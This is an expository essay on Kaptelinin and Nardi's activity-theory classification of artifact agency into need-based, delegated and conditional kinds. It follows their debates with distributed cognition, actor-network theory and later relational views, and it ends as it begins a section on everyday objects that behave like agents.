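# Kaptelinin and Nardi on the agency of artifacts in Acting with Technology

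## Activity theory and its view of people and tools before 2006

Activity theory is a school of psychology that explains the human mind through what people do with tools and with other people. Lev Vygotsky founded it in Soviet Russia in the 1920s, and his student Aleksei Leontiev developed most of the concepts that technology researchers later adopted. Victor Kaptelinin and Bonnie Nardi did much to bring the theory into the study of computer use. Kaptelinin trained in Moscow and then moved to Umeå University in Sweden, and Nardi is an American anthropologist who worked in the research laboratories of Hewlett-Packard and Apple. In *Acting with Technology*, Kaptelinin and Nardi (2006) set out the theory's principles and history and compared it with rival theories. In the next-to-last chapter, "Artifacts, Agency, and (A)symmetry", they asked in what sense an artifact can act.

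By 2006, there were collections of papers on activity theory and computers, but no textbook. Kaptelinin and Nardi wrote *Acting with Technology* to introduce beginners to activity theory and to argue for it as a basis for understanding how people relate to technology. Their account of artifacts separates three kinds of agency and depends on ideas that both had defended through the 1990s.

### Needs, motives and tools

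Every activity has a subject, the person or group who acts, and an object, the thing the subject is trying to reach, make or change. The object may be physical, like the bull's eye on a target, or an ambition, like becoming a brain surgeon. A need always lies behind it. In *Activity Theory*, a chapter in a 1996 collection that Nardi edited, Kaptelinin defines a motive as an object that satisfies a need and so by itself drives people to act. In *Concepts of Cognition and Consciousness*, an article from the same year, Nardi describes a programmer whose object is the program she is writing and whose motive is to become the best programmer in California. Nardi admits, however, that activity theorists use "object" for both.

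Leontiev divided activity into three levels according to what drives each one. For example, a man drives across town every Thursday to sing in a choir. His motive is to sing with other people, and it drives the activity as a whole. Filling the tank and reaching the hall by seven are actions, each with a goal that he holds in mind. Changing gear, which he does without thinking, is an operation. It has no goal of its own, and immediate conditions such as a hill or a red light trigger it. Bertelsen and Bødker (2003), in *Activity Theory*, match the levels to three questions an analyst can ask about any behaviour: why (activity), what (action) and how (operation).

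The levels are not fixed. When the man was learning to drive, changing gear was an action that took all his attention, and it will become an action again if he hires a car with an unfamiliar gearbox. Kaptelinin still had a practical reason to separate the levels, because people react differently to problems at each one. If the clutch is a bit stiff, the driver adapts and may not even notice. If the road is closed, he needs a new goal, and anyone who knows about the choir can guess that he will look for another route or take the train. If the choir disbands, he will be upset, and nobody can predict what he will do on Thursdays instead.

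Goal and motive can also differ when people divide work among themselves. Leontiev's example was a man who makes a hunting weapon, gives it to someone else and takes a share of the catch. His goal is to make the weapon, and his motive is hunger. In Leontiev's theory, according to Bertelsen and Bødker, only humans can separate the two, since an animal's goal and motive are always the same.

People mostly reach their objects through tools, which activity theorists call mediation. Vygotsky counted as tools both hammers, which change physical things, and calendars and multiplication tables, which people use to influence others or themselves. Using a tool also changes the user. A child who learns to add on her fingers can later add in her head. A novice pool player has to hit the ball to find out where it will go, while an expert, having practiced with a cue, can predict and plan the shot without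 using one. Kaptelinin uses "functional organ" for a human ability combined with a tool to do something new or do it better, and gives the example of eyes with glasses.

Activity theory treats people and artifacts (anything people make or shape) asymmetrically. Artifacts mediate human thought and behaviour, but activity begins with a need, and artifacts have no needs. An artifact therefore cannot be the subject of an activity, however much it shapes what the subject does. Glasses, for example, help a person see but have no need to see. In *Activity Theory and Human-Computer Interaction*, the opening chapter of the 1996 collection, Nardi argued strongly that only humans have motives and consciousness, that people and things are therefore fundamentally different, and that analysts should not reduce people to "nodes" or "agents" in a system.

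Nardi stated the premise about needs as a tenet of the theory and did not argue for it at any length. Her wording is stricter than Leontiev's. He traced the development of mind from one-celled organisms to human beings, and in Bertelsen and Bødker's summary of his work, animals too have needs and cooperate to meet them. The texts of the 1990s leave unclear whether the line depends on having needs, which would place it between living things and made things, or on human consciousness, which would place it between people and everything else.

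### What the information loop leaves out

Human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design for them, began with a different psychology. Its founders were cognitivists, who saw the human mind as an information processor. As Kaptelinin describes this view, the mind takes in data through the senses, processes them centrally and sends commands to the muscles. A computer also has input, processing and output, and cognitivists modeled a person using a machine as a closed loop in which the output of each is the input of the other.

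Kaptelinin acknowledged the loop's strengths. It describes user and computer in one vocabulary, shared with computer science, and it locates each design problem in the screen display, the user's mental model or the input device. But he objected that the loop is closed. People use computers to get something done beyond the computer, and the model leaves that purpose out. Moran's influential 1981 scheme had a "task level" at the top that should have supplied the purpose, but Moran left it vague, and the models that others built on the scheme went back to describing the loop.

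The omission has practical consequences. Nardi took an example from Malone's 1983 research on how people organise their offices. Someone arranging papers may want to find a document later, or may want it to catch her eye and remind her of a job. The behaviour looks the same in both cases, so an observer has to ask her what she intends, and software that is good for finding may be useless for reminding. The loop also leaves out culture, because it contains only one user and one machine, with no colleagues, division of labour or inherited way of working.

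There is some experimental evidence for activity theory's emphasis on development. In a study that Kaptelinin published in 1993, and that Nardi retells, people first practised with an ordinary computer menu. One group then got a menu with every item spelled out but in a new order on each trial. The other got a menu that showed only dots, with the items always in the same place. The dots were harder to use at first, but became faster and easier than the words once people were used to them. A researcher who stopped after the first few trials would have recommended the wrong menu. This is a good reason to study people for long enough to see such changes, though a cognitivist could accept it without adopting activity theory. Kaptelinin also made the stronger claim that cognitive models of skill have trouble explaining how a skill changes in kind, and not just in speed, as a person improves.

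Bertelsen and Bødker trace the earlier dissatisfaction with research on human-computer interaction to Scandinavia, where researchers in the 1970s and early 1980s worked alongside employees whose workplaces were getting computers. Those researchers turned to the mostly American literature on interaction and found that it assumed a generic user, tested novices far more than experienced people, and relied on task descriptions too tidy for real work. It also offered little on how an artifact stands between a worker and her materials. Susanne Bødker's 1987 thesis proposed activity theory as the remedy. Nardi came across activity theory in 1993 at Hewlett-Packard, when a colleague handed her an article by the Finnish researcher Kari Kuutti. In *Appropriating Theory*, she recalls being excited by his insistence on studying what people do with technical systems and why.

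Both authors wanted to keep the older work. Kaptelinin thought the information loop could fit inside a larger diagram that included the object of the work and other people, and he expected the experimental results to remain valid there. Nardi called activity theory a "radical expansion" of cognitive science. She also acknowledged that a major American journal had recently rejected a set of papers on activity theory, on the grounds that the theory was hard to learn and nobody had yet shown its benefits in specific empirical studies.

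### Distributed cognition

Like the activity theorists, Edwin Hutchins was dissatisfied with a psychology limited to the individual mind. An anthropologist influenced by cognitive science, he studied how sailors navigate a US Navy helicopter transport. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he argued that the cognition involved belongs to the crew, charts and instruments as a system, an approach known as distributed cognition. Hutchins kept the cognitivist idea that cognition is computation, the passing of representations from one medium to another, but he counted both people and equipment as media. He wanted the same theory to apply to information inside and outside a person. A bearing, for example, passes from an instrument to a sailor's eye, to his voice, to another sailor's ear and on to the chart.

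Nardi admired Hutchins's fieldwork and said she had never read a better discussion of how people use tools. She also thought Vygotsky had made most of the main points sixty years earlier, including that thinking is social and depends on tools. But she could not see why Hutchins applied the word "cognition" to a fathometer. A tool bears information and performs a function, she wrote, but it does not think, and the ship as a whole has no awareness or judgment beyond that of the people aboard. She saw what Hutchins called the cognitive properties of the group as a division of labour.

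Nardi and Hutchins disagreed partly over the meaning of the word "cognition". Nardi appealed to the dictionary, which includes awareness and judgment in its definition, but Hutchins was free to define his term differently. His most difficult example for her was a navigation problem whose solution emerged from many small adjustments, without any one sailor designing it. Hutchins said that the organisation had learned. Nardi answered that somebody still had to recognise the solution as useful and make sure that people kept to it. Her answer is plausible, but it does not show that his description was wrong.

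Nardi's argument about motive was stronger. A ship's navigation system has the goal of bringing the vessel safely into harbour, but in Hutchins's account nobody aboard has a motive of his own. Motives bring conflict and ambiguity, and Nardi pointed out that an analyst of distributed cognition would have few tools for describing a ship with a Captain Ahab on it. She also noted that Hutchins himself called the human thinker "a very special medium". If people are special, the theory cannot treat what happens inside a person in the same way as what happens outside.

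Halverson (2002) replied in *Activity Theory and Distributed Cognition*, published in an issue of the journal *Computer Supported Cooperative Work* that Nardi had co-edited. Halverson was a researcher at IBM who used Hutchins's approach in her own studies. She granted that activity theory had a real advantage in its named concepts. Analysts can use terms like "mediating artifact" and "division of labour" to decide where to look and to compare cases, whereas distributed cognition has hardly any named concepts above the level of the representation. But people who rely on named concepts can also overlook whatever has no name, and she thought her own approach stayed closer to the data.

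Halverson's example was a telephone hotline for personnel questions at a large company. A caller, perhaps a mortgage lender, wants to know whether someone really works there. Joan takes the call and types the name and social security number into a call-tracking record. The employment database runs on a different terminal about three metres away, so she copies the number onto a piece of paper, unplugs her headset and walks over to look it up. Halverson listed each step as a representation in some medium, with an agent that creates it or passes it on. The agents include Joan, the caller, the mouse, the telephone and the computer. The list shows that the call uses several memories, some in people's heads, one on a scrap of paper and others in machines. It also suggests possible design changes. Linking the two computer systems would spare Joan most of the copying and walking, and a voice-response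 unit might take her out of the call entirely.

Halverson rejected the charge that such a table denies people their humanity, saying it misread the method. The analyst leaves out what goes on inside Joan, and inside the mouse, because it is not observable and is not what the analysis is about. The analysis can include emotion when it shows in the work. The analyst uses the same vocabulary for Joan and the mouse to track information, without claiming that they are the same sort of thing.

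Nardi (2002), in *Coda and Response to Christine Halverson*, wrote that she could find no rebuttal of the charge in Halverson's paper. This is a little unfair, since Halverson had offered one, but it defended a method, while Nardi was objecting to a view of people. Nardi considered it "a major category error" to speak of human and non-human "cognitive agents" as one type, because interpretation and imagination do not reduce to computation. She also rejected Halverson's idea that activity theory has the individual at its centre, since individuals in activity theory do not exist apart from other people, artifacts and history. And she doubted that a theory could make progress while choosing a new unit of analysis for every case, remarking that biologists have species and ecosystems. Halverson had used a single phone call as the unit in one study and an issue lasting several days in another.

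Halverson probably had the stronger argument about design, at least for a job like the verification call, where the problem was how information moved. Her table would help much less in finding out, for example, why hotline staff were quitting or working around the tracking system. Nardi's questions about motive are the right ones for those problems.

Nardi did not answer one of Halverson's points. As a hotline automates, a simple call may need one person or nobody. An analysis of representations can continue as before, but Halverson thought activity theorists would struggle because they start from a subject, and no subject is present in an automated stretch of work. Nardi's reply includes a small example of this. She wrote that artifacts can process information that other artifacts produce, as a furnace responds to a thermostat. Activity theorists in 2002 could say exactly what a thermostat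 lacks. To describe what it does, they had mainly the word "mediation", which refers to a thing standing between a person and that person's object, even though the furnace may switch on while the person is asleep.

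## Three kinds of agency, 2005 to 2012

In *Some Thoughts on Agency*, a short text for the 2005 programming conference OOPSLA, Nardi proposed a vocabulary that can describe the thermostat, the furnace and the person asleep upstairs. She wrote that she had been thinking about agency because machines were becoming "more intelligent and responsive". In 1996 and 2002 she had objected to calling both people and things agents. She now used the word for anything that produces effects, including volcanoes, but divided agency into three kinds.

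Beings with need-based agency form intentions to meet their own needs, and then act on those intentions. Human needs may be biological, like food, or cultural, like singing in a choir. An agent with delegated agency carries out intentions that somebody or something else has given it. A thermostat does this when it lights the furnace at six because the householder set it the night before. Anything or anyone that produces unintended effects has conditional agency, with or without needs. By "condition" Nardi meant something that others have to reckon with.

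Nardi compared a volcano with a plant to show what is special about living things. An erupting volcano is enormously powerful, but it doesn't direct where its cinders and lava go. A plant reaches for the sun, makes chlorophyll, attracts a particular kind of bee and feeds certain birds, which scatter its seeds in the woods. Both change their surroundings, but only the plant does so in a patterned way that meets its own needs.

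Nardi had drawn a line around humans in the 1990s, but she now attributed needs to plants and an agency similar to the human kind to higher animals. Her definition of need-based agency mentions both needs and intentions, though, and a plant seems to have only needs. A young sunflower turns towards the light, but few people would say that it intends to. If intentions are essential, plants do not have need-based agency, and the contrast with the volcano is a poor guide to the category. If needs are enough, the definition includes an unnecessary condition. An ordinary artifact lacks need-based agency either way, since it has neither needs nor intentions of its own, but the choice would matter for anything that had only one of them.

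### Which entities have which kinds

Kaptelinin and Nardi gave a fuller version in 2006, in the chapter "Artifacts, Agency, and (A)symmetry". The online journal *First Monday* published the chapter in April 2007 along with two others, and Robinson (2007), in *New book "Acting with technology"*, passed the news to a mailing list. The chapter contains a table of entities and the kinds of agency that each can have. Spinuzzi (2006), in *Reading :: Acting with Technology*, called this typology perhaps the most important new development in the book. Clay Spinuzzi works in rhetoric and considers himself an activity theorist, and he had read a draft of the chapter. In his review he reported the entries for four kinds of entity:

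| Entity | Conditional agency | Delegated agency | Need-based agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural things | Yes | No | No |
| Cultural things | Yes | Yes | No |
| Domesticated living beings | Yes | Yes | In part (biological needs only) |
| Human beings | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The volcano is a natural thing. Cultural things are artifacts, and one of the book's examples is a Mars probe, which can produce an effect according to an intention that is not its own. The domesticated living beings are a varied group. In 2005 Nardi had listed domestic animals, plants and fungi, live vaccines, clones and genetically engineered organisms, all of which people have bred, grown or altered. A cow gives the farmer milk, and it grazes because it is hungry, but it has no cultural needs.

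The table also covers wild living beings and social entities, such as organisations. Nardi's 2005 text indicates that she saw higher animals and social entities as having something similar to human need-based agency, though higher animals lack the cultural needs and social entities lack the biological ones.

In a comment below Spinuzzi's review, Alan Rudy, who works in political ecology, said he generally liked the table but objected to the use of the Mars probe. He argued that if a probe has delegated agency because it carries out somebody else's intention, natural things and wild creatures can often have it too. A logger who floats timber down a river, for example, gets the river to do what he wants. Kaptelinin and Nardi could reply that engineers build a probe to carry out an intention, while the logger only takes advantage of what the river does anyway. This distinction is reasonable,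 but it makes delegation depend on how a thing came to be, and Rudy also thought the table left out much of that history. Wolves became dogs over thousands of years, and a farm cat's kittens may grow up wild in the woods, but the table has only one row for the wild and another for the domesticated.

The entries record what an entity can do, but its behavior varies from one activity to another, as Nardi pointed out, so the same entity can show different kinds of agency. A sheepdog that drives a flock through a gate at the shepherd's whistle has delegated agency. It has need-based agency at its food bowl, and conditional agency if its barking makes a passing horse bolt. The kinds can also occur together. A courier delivering a parcel carries out the sender's intention, earns the wages he lives on and blocks the street with his van.

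Nardi's 2005 wording restricts conditional agency to unintended effects, such as a hammer hitting a thumb, but later summaries loosen the definition. Spinuzzi wrote only that natural things have it because they produce effects. Rozendaal, Boon and Kaptelinin (2019), in *Objects with Intent*, similarly gave it to all objects, which produce effects "because of their physical properties". By this wider definition, a hammer also has conditional agency whenever it drives a nail.

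The wider definition is close to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls agency in a very broad sense, in which one thing acts on another whenever it causes a change in it. Such agency is virtually everywhere, so attributing it to an artifact is hardly informative. Nardi's original definition is more useful to a designer because it picks out unplanned effects that someone now has to deal with.

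### A spam filter

Suppose an email company builds a spam filter that scores each message from 0 to 1 for its resemblance to known junk and deletes everything above 0.95. A customer, Anna, switches it on because she is tired of advertisements for pills. Overnight, the filter deletes forty of them. It has delegated agency because it did what both Anna and the company intended while neither was watching.

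The next day a small firm sends Anna a job offer. The message comes from an address she has never written to, opens with "Congratulations", mentions a salary and asks her to click a link. The filter scores it 0.97 and deletes it. The firm takes her silence as a refusal and hires someone else. Nobody meant the filter to do this, so here it has conditional agency, and it has affected two parties who may never find out why. The filter has no need-based agency in either case, because the clean inbox and the job were Anna's needs.

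In each case, the filter deleted a message that scored above 0.95. The first deletions were delegated and the last was conditional because of what people had wanted from the filter, which nobody could learn by inspecting the software. An analyst would have to ask Anna and the company, just as an observer has to ask an office worker why she has left a document on top of the pile.

Nardi ended her 2005 text with a warning that everything people design to carry out their intentions can also have effects nobody intended. The more things they add to the world, living or not, the more unintended effects become possible. The oral polio vaccine, for example, contains a live but weakened virus that protects the child who swallows it. Where too few people are immune, that virus has occasionally spread from person to person for long enough to regain its power to paralyse.

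Nardi's warning is about possibilities, so it does not imply that each new invention makes the world less predictable. People install some artifacts, such as fuses and smoke alarms, to limit unintended effects. There is more reason to worry when artifacts affect one another, though Nardi did not make this argument. Ten devices form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so opportunities for unforeseen interactions grow faster than the number of devices.

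### Whose intention?

Anna and the company both wanted the pill advertisements gone, but makers and users often want different things. Suppose the company also takes money from certain advertisers and sets the filter to let their messages through, and an advertisement for garden furniture reaches Anna's inbox. The filter has carried out the company's intention, which is delegated agency. But Anna did not intend this and has to deal with the advertisement herself, which sounds like conditional agency.

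Nardi's definitions leave open whose intention counts when two people disagree, and Rozendaal and colleagues do not settle the question either. They give the designer as an example of someone who delegates agency to an artifact. A few pages later, they describe a tool as serving an aim that its user defines, but add in brackets that the aim may be the designer's.

Activity theorists could answer that the filter belongs to two activities. The subject of one is Anna, who is trying to keep up with her correspondence, and the subject of the other is the company, which is trying to earn money from advertising. When the furniture advertisement gets through, the filter has delegated agency in the company's activity and conditional agency in Anna's. This removes the contradiction, but it also makes "delegated agency" an incomplete description unless the writer specifies whose intention the artifact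 is carrying out.

### Organisations without bodies

In activity theory, every activity begins with a need, so if a company can be the subject of an activity, it must have needs. This may be why Nardi granted social entities something like need-based agency. She did not argue for it in 2005, but activity theorists had long counted groups as subjects. It is hard to describe what a choir or a company does without mentioning its aims.

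This is a problem for the rest of the scheme, because a company has no body to feed and, like a Mars probe, is a human product: people create it by drafting and registering documents. If it can still have something like needs, then the probe's lack of need-based agency cannot be due simply to its being man-made or having no metabolism. Nardi had also denied that Hutchins's ship had a mind of its own, but in 2005 she credited social entities, which include a ship's crew, with an agency similar to that of beings who form intentions.

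Nardi's best defence is that organisations consist of people. A company's directors get hungry, worry about their reputations and form intentions together in meetings, whereas a probe contains no people. But if the needs belong only to the members, the company is acting on their behalf, which Nardi calls delegated agency. Some companies fit this description well. If a man registers a company solely to own his flat, and it has no staff, it only carries out his intentions.

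An old university is a harder case because it goes on recruiting students, raising money and defending its name long after its founders have died, and few of the people who work there at any time chose those aims. One could say that the university needs to survive, or that its members keep up an inherited pattern for reasons of their own. Nardi's word "similar" fits both descriptions. Rudy, who had read the book's introduction and two of its later chapters, found much there about how subjects relate to objects and almost nothing about how they relate to their social contexts. Kaptelinin and Nardi would have needed to say more about subjects' relation to their social contexts to explain what it means for an organisation to have a need.

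### Agency and circumstances

Kaptelinin and Nardi (2012) returned to the subject in a short book, *Activity Theory in HCI*. In its third chapter, *Agency*, they credited actor-network theory with bringing an old debate about agency back into social theory. Actor-network theory describes events as the work of networks of humans and nonhumans. They held that agency is "not a simple property of a subject or thing", and that different kinds of entities can show different kinds of agency, depending on circumstances.

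Kaptelinin and Nardi also wrote that entities mediate according to the kinds of agency "they are capable of", which suggests that a situation cannot give an entity just any kind of agency. The natural reading is the one Nardi gave in 2005: what an entity is determines which kinds are possible for it, and the activity determines which of them occur. Anna's filter does nothing on anyone's behalf while it is switched off. When she switches it on, it has delegated agency and may also have conditional agency, but no setting gives it need-based agency. Rozendaal and colleagues, including Kaptelinin, likewise wrote in 2019 that technological artifacts cannot have genuine need-based agency but may appear to.

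The 2012 chapter also connects agency with the older idea of mediation. The kinds of agency a thing can have partly explain how it can help someone. A blind man, for example, might find his way to a shop with a phone or a guide dog. The phone reads out directions to the address he gave it. The dog also follows his commands, but it gets tired and hungry, so he has to plan the trip around its needs as well as his own.

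Delegation also gives activity theorists a partial answer to Halverson, who had expected them to struggle with automated work because no subject is present. When the furnace comes on at six, the sleeping householder is still the subject. This answer works as long as someone can say whose intention the machine is carrying out.

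## The dispute with actor-network theory over whether things act

Six years before Nardi wrote of delegated agency, the French sociologist and philosopher Bruno Latour, the best-known actor-network theorist, used "delegation" for much the same thing, handing over a task to an artifact. He drew a different lesson from it. Activity theorists begin with a subject, so they ask whose intention the artifact is carrying out. Latour thought this starting point divides the world too early into people who have intentions and things that carry them out. In Latour (1994), *On Technical Mediation*, he set out to show that there were many ways to escape this division. His own was symmetry, which means describing humans and nonhumans in the same terms and letting any differences between them emerge from the description.

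### The case for symmetry

Latour had a sociological reason for wanting to include things. In an essay on everyday artifacts, he compared sociologists to cosmologists looking for the missing mass of the universe. Sociologists look for social ties strong enough to hold people together and moral laws firm enough to make them behave, but find only "soft humans and weak moralities". Latour thought the missing mass was in the artifacts they had ignored. For example, a landlord who keeps asking his tenants to shut the front door will often find it open, but he can stop asking if he fits a spring.

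Latour also thought that people's aims change when they pick up a tool. In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of his 1999 book *Pandora's Hope*, he discusses the American dispute over guns. Supporters of gun control say that guns kill people, meaning that carrying a gun can turn a good citizen into a criminal. The National Rifle Association replies that people kill people, treating the gun as a neutral tool whose harm depends on who holds it. Latour thinks that both sides wrongly start from a fixed essence, either the gun's or the person's, when each changes the other. An angry man who only wanted to hurt someone may want to kill him once he has a gun in his hand. The gun changes too, because it is now pointing at somebody instead of lying in a drawer. Latour attributes the killing to the person and the gun together. "Responsibility for action must be shared among the various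 actants", he writes, using "actant" for anything, human or not, that plays a part in an action.

An analyst also cannot list the actants in advance. During a lecture, for example, nobody notices the overhead projector. When it breaks down, people notice that it consists of a lens, a bulb and many other parts, and repairers gather around it. Latour therefore refuses to start from ready-made subjects and objects, though he accepts that an analyst may end up with them.

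### The sleeping policeman

Latour's best-known example for this dispute is the speed bump, which the French call a "sleeping policeman". A university chancellor wants drivers to slow down on campus and doesn't mind why they do it. She has her engineers build a concrete bump instead of posting an officer or putting up signs. Ideally, a driver slows down for a sign because he doesn't want to endanger students, but he slows down for the bump to protect his suspension. Latour calls this change of goal "translation", and he remarks that far more people respond to the second reason than to the first, at least in France.

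Latour uses "delegation" to mean that something stands in for people who are no longer present. Once the concrete has set, the engineers can go home, and the speed bump stays in place day and night, while a police officer would eventually go off duty. Latour considered saying that the engineers had "objectified" or "materialized" their plan, but he thought these words suggested an all-powerful human imposing his will on shapeless matter. The concrete makes its own contribution, because drivers cannot argue with a bump as they could with an officer. Yet Latour also denies that the bump is merely matter, describing it as "full of engineers and chancellors and lawmakers", whose wishes have mixed with the gravel and paint. In his description, the officer and the bump are both actors, and each takes on some, but not all, of the other's characteristics.

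### Several senses of one word

Kaptelinin and Nardi answered Latour in their 2006 chapter. In Spinuzzi's account, Latour holds that speed bumps have agency "just as much as people do" because they take over police officers' duties and often perform them more faithfully. Kaptelinin and Nardi reply that he has confused different types of agency.

On Kaptelinin and Nardi's account, the speed bump on the campus road has delegated agency when it slows a speeding car, because the engineers built it to do that. When it delays an ambulance, which nobody wanted, it has conditional agency. An officer on the same road could have both kinds, since he follows orders and may cause a traffic jam by accident. But he also has need-based agency, because he acts on his own wants, such as wages, lunch and perhaps a promotion. The engineers have needs too, but the bump has none, so although it does the officer's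 job, it does not act in every sense that he does.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a thing that does an officer's job must be the same kind of agent as an officer. The difference also matters in practice, because an officer may take a bribe, wave a friend through or go on strike. If the traffic speeds up again, the chancellor may have to find out what the officer wants, but with a speed bump she only has to send someone to inspect the concrete.

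It is less clear that Latour made the mistake. The phrase "just as much as people do" is Spinuzzi's. Latour is more guarded in his chapter, where he writes that his aim is not "to extend subjectivity to things" or to treat humans like objects. In *On recalling ANT*, Latour (1999) calls actor-network theory more a method than an alternative social theory. Its defenders can therefore reply that symmetry is a rule for describing events. An analyst who follows it records whatever affected the traffic, without deciding beforehand that only people could have, and doesn't have to attribute wishes to the speed bump. Halverson had made much the same defense of her list of agents in the telephone hotline, which included both Joan and the mouse.

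If Kaptelinin and Nardi accept this reply, they must withdraw the charge of confusion, but they can still disagree with Latour about method. Someone who describes the officer and the speed bump in the same terms may not think to ask about bribes until one is discovered, while an activity theorist would ask about the officer's motives from the start. Latour's method has the advantage of drawing attention to how a task changes when people delegate it. The chancellor may have hoped for considerate drivers, but she gets drivers who protect their suspension and may speed up again once past the bump. An analyst who just labels the bump "delegated agency" could easily miss this.

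Kaptelinin and Nardi also disagree with Latour about what intentions are, and no rule of description can settle that question. Latour writes in *Pandora's Hope* that purposeful action and intentionality may not be properties of objects, "but they are not properties of humans either". He assigns them to institutions, which contradicts Kaptelinin and Nardi's view that people form intentions to meet their own needs.

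Latour's claim is plausible for the chancellor. She can intend to slow the traffic on campus only because there is a university, with roads, a budget and engineers. Activity theorists could accept most of this, since they too think people acquire many motives from their culture. The claim is much less plausible for biological needs. Latour himself says that a gunner abandoned without his gun is no longer a soldier but is still a human being. He would soon be thirsty and go looking for water, and he would not need an institution to form that intention.

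### Does mediation imply symmetry?

Spinuzzi called the classification "quite brilliant" because it exposed the shifts in meaning that had let actor-network theorists claim agency for things, though he said he was still thinking the argument over. He objected that the two chapters in which Kaptelinin and Nardi compare activity theory with its rivals took activity theory's own goals as the "gold standard" and then criticised the other theories for falling short. In his view, actor-network theory and distributed cognition were bound to fall short because they had different goals.

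The complaint carries some weight because it came from an activity theorist whose work the book cites with approval. It also applies to the speed bump. A bump's lack of needs matters to someone who studies how people develop, but it is little help to someone who wants to know how a campus keeps traffic slow at three in the morning.

Nardi did see some use for actor-network theory, and in *Appropriating Theory* named it, along with activity theory, distributed cognition and phenomenology, among the existing theories that researchers could use. Spinuzzi later used activity theory and actor-network theory together in *Network*, his book about a company he calls Telecorp.

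Spinuzzi's review also raised a harder question about activity theory's own principle of mediation. If people can act as they do only because workers, practices, artifacts and materials combine and change one another, then Vygotsky's idea of mediation seems to point to "a form of symmetry". An activity theorist who insists on human agency might even be neglecting mediation. According to Spinuzzi, Kaptelinin and Nardi anticipated this objection and responded with the classification.

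The response largely succeeds. Mediation implies that people and tools influence each other, as a violinist and her violin do. But two things can change each other without having the same kind of agency, and only the violinist wants to play well. Activity theorists can therefore accept that tools shape people as deeply as Spinuzzi suggests and still hold that only people have needs.

### Relations without equality

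Michael Kirchhoff, then at Aarhus University, reached a similar conclusion in 2009 without using activity theory. In *Material Agency*, he argues that material things have agency, but only in relation to people, and that it differs in quality from human agency. He relies on the psychologist James Gibson's concept of an affordance, which is something an environment offers to a particular creature. An axe affords chopping to someone with suitable hands and arms. This affordance depends on both the axe and the user, and is not just an idea in the user's mind.

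Kirchhoff applies this to Latour's speed bump. A bump can make people slow down only where there are drivers and an established practice of driving on roads. A student crossing the campus on foot simply steps over it. Kaptelinin and Nardi, by contrast, use their table to assign certain kinds of agency to each kind of entity, although they agree that circumstances affect which kinds of agency occur.

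Kirchhoff calls his position the weak view of material agency. He attributes to Latour the strong view, on which there is no difference in principle between what a person and a technology contribute to something they do together. Kirchhoff objects that the strong view leaves out the human body. A train passenger sees the countryside through a window that frames part of it and hides the rest, so the train shapes what she sees. But she also sees it as someone with a body, sitting in a seat and moving at high speed, and the train cannot supply that part of the experience.

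Kirchhoff probably makes Latour's view sound stronger than it was. Latour wrote that he did not want "to efface the distinct features of the various parts". But Kirchhoff's own account doesn't depend on that reading, and it gives activity theorists another way to distinguish people from artifacts. They do so by needs, while he does so by the living body. Both criteria separate a person from an axe, but they may give different results for a company. Nardi had granted social entities something similar to need-based agency. On Kirchhoff's view, it is hard to see how a company could have agency of the human kind, except through the bodies of its staff.

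In *Agencies in Technology Design*, Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who worked for many years at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, treats the capacity to act as something that arises in relations between people and things. She argues that people draw the boundary between humans and machines in practice, in particular places and periods, rather than simply finding it in nature, and that the boundary has consequences for them.

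One of her examples is Dawn Goodwin's study of anaesthesia. As a patient goes under, the work of keeping the patient alive passes step by step from her body to an arrangement of staff, machines and routines, and afterwards it passes back. In between, her body still gives signs, some of them ambiguous, which the anaesthetist has to interpret. While a machine moves air in and out of her lungs, it would be misleading to say either that she is breathing by herself or that the machine is breathing without her.

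Kaptelinin and Nardi could describe most of this. They would say the machine has delegated agency because it carries out the anaesthetist's intention. The patient is harder for them to classify, because Nardi's definition of need-based agency mentions intention as well as need, and the patient needs oxygen but cannot form an intention. Suchman doesn't have this difficulty, because she doesn't have to put the patient into a category. But however the staff arrange the equipment, the patient and the machine still differ, because the patient may die if the oxygen runs out and the machine would be unharmed.

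Following the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad, Suchman asks for an account of the relations between humans and nonhumans that also covers their asymmetries. She objects to taking the boundary between them for granted, partly because this can hide people's work. She cites Alexandra Chasin's point that a "smart" machine seems to serve its user by itself but depends on bank staff, programmers and the workers who make the chips. A table that lists the machine as one cultural thing also leaves these people out. The term "delegated" at least raises the question of who did the delegating, but the programmers and chip workers may have had no say in what the machine was for.

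### Justice and responsibility

In a remark attributed to her, Nardi defends human agency for a political reason, saying that much recent theory had weakened the case for justice and freedom. Latour's treatment of the gun shows why someone might worry about this. The victim's family want somebody to answer for the killing, but if responsibility belongs to a combination of man and gun, the man can blame the gun and its manufacturer can blame him.

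Latour could say that his approach takes more people into account. In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, he suggests redescribing the gun as what the gun lobby puts into the hands of unsuspecting children. That description extends the blame to the lobbyists but not to the gun. Anyone who uses it to demand justice relies on a difference between people and things, whether or not the theory started with one.

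For Suchman, being accountable means understanding what an arrangement of people and things does and judging who is better or worse off because of it, not just identifying who made something. She presents this as part of a feminist effort to distribute rewards more justly, so a theorist can locate agency in relations without giving up on justice.

Suppose the campus speed bumps hurt a bus passenger with an injured back every morning. Nobody intended this, so Kaptelinin and Nardi would call it conditional agency. That term identifies the harm as a side effect, but it does not settle who ought to fix it. Suchman's approach is better for noticing the passenger, because it directs attention to the people an arrangement harms. To get the bumps changed, though, the passenger will have to complain to the chancellor or the engineers, who can understand what she needs and decide to act.

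## Robots and AI agents, 2015 to 2026

By the late 2010s, ordinary households owned machines that acted without waiting for a command, such as robot vacuum cleaners and voice assistants. In 2019, Kaptelinin returned to the agency of artifacts with Rozendaal and another designer from Delft. They used the name "Objects with Intent" for everyday things that also behave like agents. One of their examples is a bedside lamp that dims as the evening goes on and becomes harder to brighten the longer its owner stays up. They proposed that people could treat such objects as partners, which is surprising because in Kaptelinin's earlier scheme with Nardi, artifacts have no needs of their own.

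### A ball for children in hospital

The proposal draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three ways to predict what something will do. A thermostat's behavior can be predicted from its physics, because heat expands the fluid inside it, or from its design, because its makers built it to hold a set temperature. The third way, the "intentional stance", is to treat the thermostat as if it had beliefs and desires and acted sensibly on them. This adds nothing for a simple thermostat. But if the device learns a family's habits and weighs comfort against cost, assuming it "wants to save money until we get home" may be the quickest way to predict what it will do.

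Rozendaal and colleagues used Dennett's theory to explain why people treat objects as agents, and Leontiev's to explain why such objects only seem to have needs.

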